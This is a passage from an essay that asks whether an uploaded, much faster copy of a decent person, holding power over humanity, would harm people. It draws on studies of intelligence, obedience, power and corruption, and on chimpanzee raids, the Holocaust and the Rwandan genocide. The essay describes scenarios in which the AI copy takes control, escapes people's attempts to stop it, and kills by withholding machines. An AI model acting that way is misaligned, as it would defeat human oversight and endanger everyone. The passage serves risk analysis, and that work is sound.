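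Proto and colleagues think the lower-scoring students had much the same aims as the higher-scoring ones but carried them out less consistently. Lower-scoring students were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points immediately but often led their partner to stop cooperating. Higher-scoring students were, if anything, stricter with partners who defected. In a game where defecting against a cooperating partner brought no immediate gain, the two groups cooperated equally well. Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, made people cooperate more at first, but the effect wore off.

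There is some evidence that calculation doesn't fully explain why more intelligent people cooperate more. Proto and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Burks and colleagues (2009), in which one player could send money to another, who could then send some back. The pair played only once, so the second player had nothing to gain by returning anything. More intelligent people still sent more as first players. As second players, they returned more to generous partners and less to stingy ones, so they seem to have been readier both to reward and to punish.

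Brighter people don't always treat less able partners well. In sessions that mixed students of different abilities, the brighter ones didn't profit at the others' expense, and may even have taught them to cooperate. But those students didn't know how their partners had scored, whereas the copy would know exactly how much slower everyone else was. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence, and the more intelligent players then trusted less able partners less. In one version of another game, where players had to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred.

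The students also had partners who could retaliate, which made cooperation profitable. If a partner has to cooperate whatever happens, a player who cares only about points should always defect, earning 50 points each time instead of 48, and a more intelligent player would presumably notice this sooner. People could not retaliate against the copy, so it would have no strategic reason to cooperate with them unless it still needed something they could withhold. Copies could retaliate against each other, so they might cooperate very well among themselves.

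### Intelligence and callousness

People can also harm others without violence, for example by manipulating them. Psychologists use the name "dark triad" for psychopathy, narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance) and Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate others). These traits might be more common among very intelligent people, because they can exploit others and get away with it, or among less intelligent people, because they find it harder to succeed honestly.

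Neither idea gets much support. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples with a total of 10,313 people. The average correlations between intelligence and the three traits were all between −0.05 and 0.03. The review left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, the people most likely to have extreme scores.

*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) drew on 143 studies and included prisoners. The correlation between intelligence and psychopathy was −0.075, and those with narcissism and Machiavellianism were close to zero. The small link with psychopathy came largely from impulsive and criminal behaviour, while charm and manipulativeness had no connection with intelligence.

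Michels also pooled the original data from seven studies, covering 966 people, and found a correlation of −0.32 between psychopathy and intelligence. In most of the individual studies it was only about −0.1. Michels suggests that each study may have included too narrow a range of people to reveal the full link. But pooling can also create a correlation, so the larger analysis is probably the better guide. If the people in one study have higher psychopathy scores and lower intelligence scores than the people in another, combining the two produces a negative correlation even if neither study shows one.

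Clearer Thinking, the organization that makes the podcast on which Soares appeared, tested 701 people and found a correlation of −0.24 between intelligence and sadism. Sadism is closer to hatred than the other traits are, so this would be mildly encouraging if other researchers confirmed it. On the other hand, *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress* cites a more recent meta-analysis by Stanek and Ones that did link Machiavellianism to the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Much of this research also relies on self-reports, and intelligent manipulators may know not to admit that they manipulate people.

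A correlation near zero means callous people are about as common among the very intelligent as among everyone else. If 0.6% of adults have psychopathy, and both traits follow bell curves with a correlation of −0.075, about 0.3% of people with an IQ of 145 would have it. Copies of a million such people would still include about 3,000 with psychopathy, so selecting people for intelligence would be a poor way to select for kindness.

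Intelligence might make callous people more dangerous. Frisell and colleagues mention clinical studies in which more intelligent people with psychopathic personalities seemed more prone to violence than less intelligent ones. Michels regards the question as open. This pattern would make sense if intelligence is separate from goals.

### Nuremberg and Wannsee

In 1945, the psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave intelligence tests to 21 Nazi leaders awaiting trial at Nuremberg. According to The Vintage News (2016), their average score was 128, a level that only about 2% of people reach. History Room (2021) lists the former economics minister Hjalmar Schacht as the highest scorer, with 143. Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who had governed the occupied Netherlands, scored 141, and Hermann Göring scored 138. Julius Streicher, who published an antisemitic newspaper, had the lowest score, 106, which is still above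 average.

The exact figures may not be reliable. Gilbert had trained in social rather than clinical psychology and, according to The Paris Review, had little experience of diagnostic testing. Even accurate scores would not show whether more intelligent people do more harm, because these men had risen to run ministries, armies and a navy, and nobody gave the same test to a similar group of Allied leaders. The man with the highest score was one of the three the court acquitted.

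The Wannsee conference raises the same problem. On 20 January 1942, fifteen senior officials met in a villa outside Berlin to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. Jasch and Kreutzmüller report in *The Participants* that ten had been to university and eight held doctorates. They add that a doctorate in law or philosophy was considerably easier to get in the 1920s than it is now, and that legal training was common among top civil servants. A meeting of senior German officials about something harmless might have had a similar proportion of doctorates. Heinrich Müller, the head of the Gestapo, also attended, and he hadn't finished secondary school.

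So neither group is evidence that intelligence leads people to mass murder, but both show that intelligence and education don't reliably prevent it. In the Swedish study, Frisell and colleagues counted how many men had a conviction, not how much harm each man did, so a man who had once threatened someone counted the same as a murderer. A study of ordinary convictions would also miss most of the killings that governments order, because governments rarely prosecute them. Intelligent people may be both less likely to commit violence themselves and more likely to reach positions from which they can have thousands of people killed.

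The officials at Wannsee also cooperated well. When Reinhard Heydrich, who had called the meeting, sent out the minutes, he wrote that the offices involved had reached complete agreement. If intelligence helps a group cooperate, as it did among the students at Warwick, it will help the group pursue any goal, good or bad.

### Beyond the human range

Almost everyone has an IQ between 55 and 145, and the Swedish test divided the whole range into nine steps. Someone who measured only children aged two to twelve might conclude that a forty-year-old would be more than three metres tall. The trend in violence could likewise stop or reverse outside the range that anyone has measured. Even within the nine steps, Frisell and colleagues' model slightly overestimated convictions at both ends.

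Comparing two people also may not show what would happen if one of them became more intelligent. A man who was brighter than his brother at 18 was usually brighter as a child too, and he may have had an easier time at school and more praise from his teachers. If those experiences made him less violent, extra intelligence would not have the same effect on an adult, whose childhood is already over. The pharmacist has also never badly hurt anyone, so extra intelligence could not make her much less violent.

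## Laboratory experiments on harming others and on holding power

The pharmacist's copy would differ from her in situation as well as intelligence, because it would have power over almost everyone and nobody could punish it. Psychologists and economists can create much weaker versions of these conditions, usually for about an hour, and observe how ordinary volunteers behave.

### Reluctance to hurt a stranger

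Most people will give up some money to avoid hurting someone they will never meet. In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014) divided 160 adults into pairs, each with a decider and a receiver who didn't know each other's identity. The researchers gave everyone mild electric shocks to find a level that hurt but was bearable. Each decider then made about 150 choices alone at a computer, such as between 7 shocks for £10 and 10 shocks for £15. The decider always got the money, but the shocks would go to the decider in half the choices and to the receiver in the other half. At the end, the researchers carried out one of the choices.

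The University of Oxford's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others* gives the average prices. Deciders gave up 20p per shock to spare themselves and 40p to spare the stranger. They wanted 30p for each extra shock to themselves and 50p for each extra shock to the stranger. They knew their choices would stay secret, so fear of what the stranger would think is unlikely to explain the difference.

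Still, 50p is not much. In the example above, the three extra shocks bring in £5, or about £1.67 each, so an average decider would take the money and let the stranger have the shocks. The same people gave only 20% of their winnings to charity, so they seem to have minded causing pain much more than failing to help.

Researchers often describe these choices with a simple formula. The decider takes the more painful option if

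(1 − κ)Δm − κΔs > 0

where Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much she minds the shocks compared with the money. If we count the money in pounds, her price per shock is κ/(1 − κ). A κ of one third gives a price of 50p, and a κ of 0.9 gives £9. Only someone with a κ of exactly 1 would refuse at any price. The formula works well enough for mild shocks, but it would be absurd for killing, since a person who sells a shock for 50p would not sell a life for some large multiple of that.

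The extra concern for strangers is also fragile. Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, gave 80 people a similar task and found the extra concern when the deciders stood to gain money, but not when they were trying to avoid losing it. In a second experiment, a nasal spray of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, restored the extra concern when people were trying to avoid losses, apparently because it made them more likely to see the task as harming someone. So the copy might be less careful with people if it thought it was protecting what it already had, for example from a rival mind that people were building.

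*Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* (Volz and colleagues, 2017) again found that people would give up money to spare others pain, but they were very reluctant to accept pain to benefit someone else. People are better at not hurting strangers than at helping them. This hardly matters for most purposes, but it matters more for an agent as powerful as the copy, because humans might need its help to survive, for instance if its factories were heating the planet.

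How reluctant a person is to harm others also depends on brain chemistry. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett and her colleagues report that citalopram, a common antidepressant, made people less willing to inflict shocks on themselves or on others. A small error in copying that chemistry could presumably make an agent more or less reluctant to do harm.

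### Pretending to kill someone

Some of this reluctance may be an aversion to violent movements themselves. In *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012) asked volunteers to hit a plastic pipe that stood in for a man's shin with a hammer, smash a rubber hand with a rock, fire a replica gun in the man's face, draw a rubber knife across his throat and smack a baby doll against a table. The experimenter explained each time that nobody would get hurt. Other volunteers watched someone else do these things, and a third group did harmless actions that took similar effort, such as hammering an imaginary nail.

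The researchers measured how much each person's blood vessels tightened, a sign of stress, by dividing blood pressure by the amount of blood the heart was pumping. In the minute before an action, resistance in the vessels rose by an average of 75 units in people about to perform the violence, 34 in people about to watch it and 29 in people about to do something harmless. This suggests that the volunteers were upset by more than the thought of a victim's pain, which should have made watching about as stressful as doing. But those who performed the violence and those who watched it reported feeling equally bad afterwards, so only the bodily measure separated them.

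The study had 108 volunteers, but the researchers excluded 33 from the bodily measurements, mostly because of faulty equipment or implausible readings. In a separate experiment, people whose blood vessels tightened more during difficult mental arithmetic were less willing to approve of pushing someone off a sinking lifeboat to save the others. The correlation was −0.31 among only 51 people, and it disappeared when the researchers used yes-or-no answers instead of ratings.

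Cushman and colleagues point out that signing a torture order or pressing a button to drop a bomb involves none of the movements people associate with hurting someone, so it may not set off the same response. This is worrying because the copy, if it killed people, would probably do so by sending instructions to machines. But the deciders in the shock experiment also acted by pressing keys, and they still gave up money to spare a stranger. The copy would lose the part of its reluctance that depends on making violent movements, such as swinging a hammer, but it might keep the part that depends on knowing what happens to people.

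### People who carry on when someone asks them to

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale that they were helping with research on punishment and learning. Each volunteer had to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, rising in steps from 15 to 450 volts. The other man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, he demanded to be let out at 150 volts, later screamed, and eventually went silent. If the volunteer hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue. Twenty-six of 40 volunteers went to 450 volts.

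In *Replicating Milgram*, Burger (2009) repeated part of Milgram's experiment with 70 adults. To avoid distressing them, he stopped each session once it was clear whether the person would go past 150 volts. In the version closest to Milgram's, 70% were ready to go on, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's volunteers. In Milgram's experiment, 79% of those who went past 150 volts continued to the maximum of 450. If the same share had done so in Burger's, about 55% of his participants would have reached 450 volts.

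That estimate assumes a lot. Elms (2009), who had assisted Milgram, questioned how closely Burger had replicated the original, since his volunteers never reached the screaming. Burger had also screened out people who seemed likely to find the experience too stressful. Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram’s Experiment Today?* describes a later experiment by Dariusz Dolinski and colleagues that found even more obedience than Milgram had, though with weaker shocks.

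Nobody can give the copy orders, so obedience alone would not be much of a danger. But the psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think Milgram's volunteers were not simply obeying. They argue that the volunteers believed in science, identified with the experimenter's purpose, and thought they were doing something unpleasant for a worthwhile cause. The experimenter had four set replies to a reluctant volunteer, including that the experiment required him to continue and, last, that he had no other choice. In Burger's study, everyone who heard the last reply refused to continue.

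This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only people who had already resisted three times heard the final order. Haslam, Reicher and a colleague therefore tested the replies separately in an online task. Volunteers had to choose insulting words to describe groups of people who became steadily more likeable, beginning with the Ku Klux Klan and ending with a family on a walk. Volunteers who were told that the research required them to continue went on longer than those who were told they had no choice. The result supports their reading, although insulting people in photographs is very different from giving a man what seem to be electric shocks.

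If they are right, the experiments are more relevant to the copy than they first appear. The copy could adopt a cause on its own, and nobody would be in a position to talk it out of one. But someone has to supply a reason for the harm. In another version, Milgram let 40 volunteers choose the voltage themselves. Only one used the highest, and the rest mostly stayed near the bottom of the scale. These volunteers were closest to the copy's position on an ordinary day, because they had the power to hurt someone and no particular reason to do it.

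All these figures may exaggerate people's willingness to hurt others, because a volunteer who suspected that the shocks were fake could go to 450 volts without meaning to hurt anyone. When Milgram surveyed his volunteers later, only a little over half said they had fully believed that the other man was getting painful shocks.

### Paying to make others poorer

Some people do harm without anyone encouraging them. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) let people pay to destroy, or "burn", each other's money. According to Reason (2002), people in groups of four started with nearly equal sums and gambled with them on a computer. Everyone could see that two of the four received extra cash. Participants could then burn what the others had.

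According to innovations-report's *New Research Shows Just How Much We Hate Winners*, 62% of the players burned some of the other players' money. Doubling the price of burning generally cut the amount they burned by less than half, so the burners spent more in total. In a related experiment, Zizzo's *Fear the Evil Eye* found that almost half the players burned money and that they destroyed about 23% of what the others had earned.

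The richest players lost the most, and many burners, especially the poorer ones, cared whether someone had deserved the money. This suggests envy and a rough sense of fairness more than a general dislike of people. The copy would have more than anyone else, so this evidence suggests that ordinary people would have more reason to resent it than it would to resent them. But people who know that others resent them often resent them back, so this is only partly reassuring.

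In Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh's *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2008), two players received the same amount of money, so neither had inequality as an excuse for destroying the other's. Over repeated rounds, each decided how much of the other's money to destroy, and gained nothing by doing so. In one version, a computer also destroyed money at random, so players could never be sure whether their partner or the computer was responsible. Players in this version destroyed money in almost 40% of their decisions. They rarely did so when they could see exactly what their partner had done, and Abbink and Sadrieh attributed the difference to fear of retaliation.

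In the toy model, hiding behind the computer lowers c (the player's cost and risk) without obviously changing w (her concern for the other person). Destruction rose from rare to common, so at least some players must have had a w slightly below zero towards a stranger who had done nothing to them, or must have enjoyed the destruction enough to outweigh a slight concern. This result is uncomfortable evidence about an agent whose c is almost always near zero.

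There are less alarming explanations. Players in this game could only destroy money or leave it alone, and some may have pressed the button because they were bored or thought the experimenter expected it. The victim lost a small sum that he had owned for a few minutes. People may be playful about destroying a stranger's winnings but not about causing him pain. Players in the shock experiment could also act in secret, and could even profit from the shocks, yet they gave up money to spare a stranger.

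People also harm others more readily when they have an excuse. In *The moral costs of nastiness* (2009), Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann had pairs of players decide once whether to pay to reduce each other's money. Players did so more often if there was some chance that the other player would lose the money anyway. An agent that concluded that humanity was doomed might find a similar excuse for hastening its end, though it would still need a reason to want that.

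### Helping your own side without hurting the other

If a million copies of the pharmacist came to see ordinary people as outsiders, it would matter whether loyalty to a group normally brings hostility to everyone else. Loyalty and hostility are hard to tell apart in most contests because people help their own side by hurting the other, as a soldier does when he fights for his country.

In *“In-Group Love” and “Out-Group Hate” as Motives for Individual Participation* (2008), Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv designed a game to separate the desire to help one's own group from the desire to harm another. In a version with invented numbers, two groups of three play, and each player has some tokens worth £2 each. She can keep a token or put it in a pool that pays £1 to each member of her group. Contributing leaves her £1 worse off but pays her group £3 in total, so it is generous. She can instead put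 the token in a second pool, which pays her group the same amount but also takes £1 from each member of the other group. Someone who only wants to help her own group has no reason to choose the second pool.

Players who contributed used the harmless pool almost every time. But when the researchers removed the harmless pool, people contributed to the harmful one. So people with no ill will towards outsiders may still hurt them if that is the only way to help their own side. A group of copies with plenty of resources would usually have other ways to help its own side.

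These players were strangers the researchers had just put into groups, and real enemies might behave differently. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, used groups that already existed outside the laboratory. Their players were also mostly reluctant to hurt the other side, except when the division between the groups was moral. In a second version, players chose between helping only their own group and helping both, and those from groups with stronger enmity were more likely to help only their own.

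Both exceptions apply to the copies. They might come to think that ordinary people were doing something monstrous, for example to animals, which would make the division between the two groups a moral one. And if people depended on machines that the copies ran, the copies could kill a great many people just by not running the machines for them.

### Giving people power

Studies of real leaders can't easily show whether power corrupts, because corrupt people may be more eager to become leaders. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, avoided this problem by choosing the leaders themselves. Each leader decided how much money to take and how much to leave for the followers. Some leaders had more followers than others, and some had more options to choose from, which the researchers call discretion. A leader who took an extra 5 units made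 the followers lose 6, so taking more left the group as a whole worse off.

The researchers start from a model in which a leader who takes x has a utility of

U(x) = L + lx − θ(p) × max(x − n, 0)

Here L is what she starts with, l is what she gains from each step of x, and n is the most that people think a leader may fairly take. Only steps beyond n trouble her. Each of them causes discomfort of size θ, roughly a pang of guilt, and θ depends on her power, p. Suppose that l is 5, n is 2 steps and the maximum is 10. If θ is 8, a third step would bring her 5 in money and 8 in guilt, so she stops at 2. If power lowers θ to 3, every further step is worth taking, so she goes to 10 and the followers lose 60 instead of 12.

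This contradicts the toy model's assumption that capability leaves concern for others unchanged. If power itself reduces guilt, the copy could lose some of the conscience it got from the pharmacist, however kind the copy was at first.

In an experiment with 478 people, having more followers or more discretion made leaders more corrupt. In a second experiment, with 240 people, leaders made repeated decisions and were told what participants had said a responsible leader should do. Powerful leaders with high testosterone were the most corrupt. Leaders who scored well on a questionnaire about honesty behaved better at first, but power still made them more corrupt. This last finding is the most worrying for the copy, because the case for trusting the copy rests largely on the pharmacist having been a decent woman beforehand.

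However, leaders with more options may act more corruptly because worse options are available to them, rather than because they feel less guilt. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, varied the same two kinds of power and also measured how leaders reasoned about moral questions. Leaders with more followers reasoned in a less principled way. More discretion let leaders act more selfishly, but apparently not by changing their reasoning. This is some evidence that power over people changes how leaders think, and that discretion lets them do what they already wanted.

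*Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), by DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, found that people with a strong moral identity, meaning that being a good person matters a lot to their idea of who they are, acted less selfishly when they felt powerful. People with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly. Both results appeared in a survey of working adults and in a laboratory experiment. Feeling powerful seemed to make people with a strong moral identity notice moral questions more and the others notice them less. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review of the research, similarly suggests that people's own characteristics may decide whether power leads to good or harm.

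Moral identity resembles the pride that Byrnes thinks keeps people honest when nobody is watching, so this result would count in the copy's favour if the pharmacist had a strong enough moral identity. But it is hard to reconcile with Bendahan and colleagues' finding that honesty did not protect leaders. Honesty and moral identity are different traits, and the two teams also studied different kinds of power. DeCelles and colleagues studied people's sense of their own power. Bendahan and colleagues gave leaders control of other people's money and watched them use it repeatedly, which is closer to the power the copy would have. Their result therefore deserves more weight here, at least until someone tests moral identity in the same way.

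### Findings about power that did not hold up

The Stanford prison experiment is the most famous experiment on power and among the least reliable. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo had students play guards and prisoners in a university basement, and he stopped after six days because the guards had become cruel. Recordings later showed that his team had encouraged the guards to be tough. Haslam and Reicher ran a similar experiment for the BBC without that encouragement, and their guards were so uneasy about using their power that the prisoners overthrew them.

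Some smaller findings have also failed to replicate. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that, among 42 participants, standing in an expansive pose for two minutes raised testosterone and made people more willing to take risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people, who said they felt more powerful but showed no change in testosterone or risk-taking. Another well-known study, by Adam Galinsky and colleagues, found that thinking about a time when they had power made people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. Many Labs 3, a large project, tested this at about twenty sites and did not find the effect.

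Bendahan and colleagues cite Galinsky's study as one reason to expect power to corrupt. Their results don't depend on that study, but their explanation of the results is weaker without it. They also object that many earlier experiments only asked participants to imagine having power, which encourages participants to behave as they think powerful people should. DeCelles and colleagues' laboratory experiment used this kind of method, so it needs to be replicated independently before anyone relies much on its results.

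### A few pounds and an hour of power

Because the stakes are small, the games may exaggerate how much serious harm people would do. Someone who would destroy £5 of a stranger's money might never burn down the stranger's house. The games may also understate the harm, because a leader who resists taking a few extra pounds might still seize a country.

Participants in these experiments also hold power very briefly. A volunteer who leads three strangers for an hour knows throughout that she will then go home to people who can argue with her. At the copy's speed, an hour of thought takes 3.6 seconds of ordinary time, so even if the laboratory results carried over perfectly, they would cover only about the first four seconds of the copy's behavior.

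Secrecy in a laboratory is never complete. The deciders could hide their choices from the receivers, but they knew researchers were collecting the data. This probably makes people behave better than they would if unobserved, though other kinds of evidence are needed to show how much decency depends on the chance of being caught.

Nobody in any of these experiments showed a wish to exterminate anyone. The burners wanted richer players to have less, the corrupt leaders wanted followers' money, and most players in the group games left outsiders alone. But nobody offered them the chance to kill people, and even if someone could ask such volunteers honestly whether they wanted everyone dead, the samples would be too small to rule it out. If a share r of people had this wish, the chance of finding nobody with it among n randomly chosen volunteers would be

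(1 − r)ⁿ

If 0.3% of people had the wish, a sample of 1,000 volunteers would have about a 5% chance of including none of them. So even if none of 1,000 volunteers had the wish, about 3,000 in a million copies still could. Rulers with unchecked power are rarer than volunteers, but some have held it over millions of people for decades.

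## The historical record of mass killing

Researchers can't ethically give volunteers the power to destroy a people, but many ordinary men have held that power, and some used it. Most seem to have had much the same social instincts as the pharmacist, so their cases can help show what those instincts allow when far more than a few pounds is at stake.

### Killing at little risk

Chimpanzees are a useful comparison because they kill their neighbours without orders, ideology or propaganda. *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies than human impacts* (Wilson, Boesch and colleagues, 2014) pools five decades of records from 18 chimpanzee communities and reports 152 killings in 15 of them, or about one per community every three years. Fieldworkers saw 58 of the killings, inferred 41 and suspected the other 53.

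Excluding suspected cases, 63% of the victims belonged to a different community from their attackers, although chimpanzees seldom meet their neighbours. Researchers at one site in Uganda saw the chimpanzees they followed meet outsiders on only 1.9% of days. If that is typical, a day when chimpanzees meet outsiders is roughly ninety times as deadly as a day when they don't.

In the 30 killings between communities for which Wilson and colleagues knew the numbers on both sides, the attackers also outnumbered the defenders, by a median of eight to one. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham's *Evolution of Coalitionary Killing* (1999) had predicted this pattern with the imbalance-of-power hypothesis, which holds that natural selection favours killing rivals when the killers run almost no risk. Each dead neighbour makes the next contest easier to win. At Ngogo in Uganda, chimpanzees killed many of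 their neighbours and took over more land. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (2025) reports that the females then had more young and more of the infants survived.

In the toy model, these chimpanzees have something to gain from killing (g) and little or no concern for outsiders (w), so they attack when the risk (c) is low. They seem to assess the risk before attacking. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* describes an experiment in which researchers played the call of a strange male through a loudspeaker, and only parties with at least three adult males approached the loudspeaker.

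Researchers observed mountain gorillas for a long time without seeing several of them join in a severe attack on one victim. Such attacks began after the population changed so that many gorillas lived in groups with several adult males. *Observations of severe and lethal coalitionary attacks in wild mountain gorillas* finds that the attacks fit Wrangham's hypothesis well. The gorillas' motives may not have changed. Their earlier restraint was therefore poor evidence of how they would behave once attacking became safe, and the same could be true of the pharmacist.

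Wilson and colleagues found that killings by chimpanzees rose with the number of males and population density, but not with any of their three measures of human impact, and that chimpanzees at the site people had altered most killed nobody. These findings are evidence against the view, held by some researchers, that human interference causes chimpanzee violence. ProSocial World's *Chimpanzee violence explained* defends that view, arguing that chimpanzees living near people are adapting to lost forest, crops and poachers.

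Bonobos are a better reason for caution, because they are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are. Wilson and colleagues found only one suspected killing in four bonobo communities. A 2026 report, *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos*, describes an infant that died after females from another group separated it from its mother, but this single case doesn't resemble a chimpanzee raid. In *Tribal violence comes naturally to chimpanzees* (Weiler, 2014), the primatologist Frans de Waal says that people too are peaceful "most of the time, in most locations". Wrangham himself rejects the idea that a biological basis for violence makes it inevitable.

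One of the chimpanzee cases is especially relevant to the copy. In the 1970s, at Gombe in Tanzania, the males of one community killed the males of a smaller one until the smaller community no longer existed. It had split off from the larger one a few years before, so the killers had once lived alongside their victims.

### Policemen in Poland and farmers in Rwanda

Reserve Police Battalion 101 consisted mostly of middle-aged, working-class men from Hamburg. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, this unit of fewer than 500 men shot at least 38,000 Jews in sixteen months and sent another 45,000 to the gas chambers at Treblinka. German investigators questioned the men after the war, so we have their own accounts of why they killed, although they had strong reasons to lie.

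Germany's Reserve Police Battalion 101 carried out its first massacre at the Polish town of Józefów in July 1942. Its commander, Major Trapp, wept as he gave the order and offered to excuse anyone who was not up to it. About a dozen men accepted at once. The historian Christopher Browning read the interrogations of 210 former members and estimates in *Ordinary Men* (Browning, 2024 excerpt) that 10% to 20% of the battalion never became killers.

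In Rwanda in 1994, Hutu leaders organized the murder of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority in about a hundred days. *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?* (Straus, 2004) estimates that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part. Straus interviewed 210 men and women who had confessed and been sentenced, and asked how many people had been in their group and where the members came from. The average was 22 attackers from each of the smallest administrative districts. He multiplied this by the 5,852 districts where he thought killing took place, which gave 128,744. He then adjusted that figure to account for soldiers, changes in the groups from day to day, and places with few attacks.

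That is 14 to 17% of Hutu men aged 18 to 54, which would mean about five in six attacked nobody. Straus's estimate involves a good deal of guesswork, but Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell (2023), in *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda*, reached a similar figure by a different method. They matched records from about 1.6 million local trials and found that about 230,000 people had been convicted of violence. The courts made mistakes, and other researchers have put the number of attackers at 400,000 or more.

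Few policemen in the battalion refused to kill, while most Hutu men in Rwanda stayed out of the killing. The two groups aren't quite comparable, because the policemen had orders to be at the massacre and most Rwandan farmers could stay away. Ordinary people in both groups killed, but their motives differed in ways that matter for the copy.

### Why they did it

Fear of punishment explains little about why the policemen killed. Browning says that in hundreds of trials after the war, no defendant or lawyer documented a case in which a man suffered the dire punishment that was supposed to follow from refusing to shoot unarmed civilians. In Rwanda this fear was more reasonable, since the killers also murdered Hutu who refused to join them. According to Shaw's *Review of Straus, The Order of Genocide* (2007), Straus found that most participants acted mainly out of fear of other Hutu, while the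 local organizers were more afraid of the Tutsi-led rebel army and were reacting to the president's assassination. Fear of each other could similarly lead a million copies of the agent to do what few of them wanted, although it could not motivate a copy that is alone and unchallenged.

Obedience doesn't explain the policemen very well either, because the officer who gave the order had offered to excuse them. Browning thinks conformity mattered more. The shooting was a horrible job that somebody in the unit had to do, and a man who stepped out was leaving it to his friends. Most of those who refused said they were too weak, which avoided suggesting that the others were doing wrong. This looks a lot like Byrnes's Approval Reward, making these men kill because the people whose opinion they cared about were killing. In Rwanda, only one of the prisoners Straus interviewed said he had attacked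 on his own.

A lone copy would have no comrades to impress, so it would lose this reason to kill. It would also lose the everyday pressure to behave decently, which comes from the same drive.

At least in Rwanda, more people took part for gain than took part in the killing. Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues estimate that between 618,000 and 654,000 people were guilty only of property crimes, nearly three times as many as were guilty of violence. For the policemen, gain mostly meant advancing their careers. Two men who refused to shoot said they had good civilian jobs to go back to and didn't need promotion. The copy has no use for cattle or a pension, but it might want other things that people have, such as energy or land.

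Historians disagree most about ideology. In a 1996 debate at the Holocaust museum in Washington, published as *The "Willing Executioners"/"Ordinary Men" Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier), the political scientist Daniel Goldhagen argued that the killers thought the murder of the Jews was just. He said that fierce hatred of Jews had become normal in Germany long before Hitler, and that Germans would not have killed the Danes if ordered to. His best example is a march from the Helmbrechts camp near the end of the war. One of Himmler's officers ordered the guards to stop killing and treat the prisoners well. Over the next three weeks the guards still killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women, but none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish women who had set out with them.

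Obedience doesn't easily explain the killings on the march, and pressure from comrades doesn't explain why the guards killed only Jews. But the conduct of guards on one march doesn't show what most Germans believed, and Goldhagen's claim that the vast majority were ready to kill goes well beyond his evidence. Browning examined the police training pamphlets and found them too dull to turn anyone into a murderer. Straus, writing about Rwanda in *The Order of Genocide*, also gives more weight to civil war, a powerful state and official ethnic categories than to hatred or radio propaganda.

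The dispute between Browning and Goldhagen matters less for an agent with human social instincts than for German history. If Browning is right, normal people will kill when their friends do, and if Goldhagen is right, they will kill when they have learned that a group is evil. Neither explanation requires the killers to have lacked sympathy for their own families. Goldhagen's explanation would also apply to an agent with no comrades, if it came to believe something terrible enough about humanity.

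Dehumanization makes killing easier, and Browning thinks war encourages it by excluding the enemy from the people to whom anyone has obligations. One killer quoted by Goldhagen said he and his comrades had not regarded Jews as human. But soldiers in occupied Poland also made Jews polish their boots and beat them for being slow to tip their hats. The soldiers were demanding respect, which people don't demand from things. In Byrnes's terms, they still detected their victims as people, but as enemies. Their cruelty depended on recognizing that the victims had feelings.

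The policemen felt scarcely any responsibility for the killing when they later loaded people onto trains and others killed them out of sight, although the policemen knew what they were helping to do. The copy could keep every death out of sight.

### What tends to come before a genocide

Interviews with killers can't show why one country has a genocide and a similar country doesn't. In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003), the political scientist Barbara Harff compared 126 civil wars and collapses of government that began between 1955 and 1997. Mass murder of an ethnic or political group followed in 35 of them. She looked for conditions, measured a year beforehand, that distinguished these 35 from the rest.

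Her best model uses six risk factors and classified 74% of the cases correctly. The risk was higher if the upheaval was severe, the country had already had a genocide, the rulers came mainly from an ethnic minority, the rulers held an ideology that excluded some group, the government was autocratic, or the country traded little with the rest of the world.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because predicting no genocide in every case would be right in 91 of the 126 cases, or 72%, while missing all 35 genocides. If Harff's model was right 74% of the time for both genocides and non-genocides, it would have identified about 26 of the 35 genocides and raised about 24 false alarms, so roughly half its warnings would have been wrong. She also tested the model on the same cases she used to fit it, which usually makes a model look more accurate than it is.

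Her list is still some evidence about when ordinary instincts become dangerous. Harff started with wars and collapses because nearly all the genocides of the period happened during or soon after one. Secure governments at peace seldom tried to wipe anyone out. A copy that had been in charge for a long time would resemble a secure government, even if it was an autocrat with no need to trade. The riskiest time would probably be earlier, while the copy was taking over or people were still trying to stop it.

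### When one side was far stronger

Genocides within a country often begin with rulers who fear losing power. Colonial conquest is closer to the more capable agent's situation, because in many colonies the weaker side had little chance of winning.

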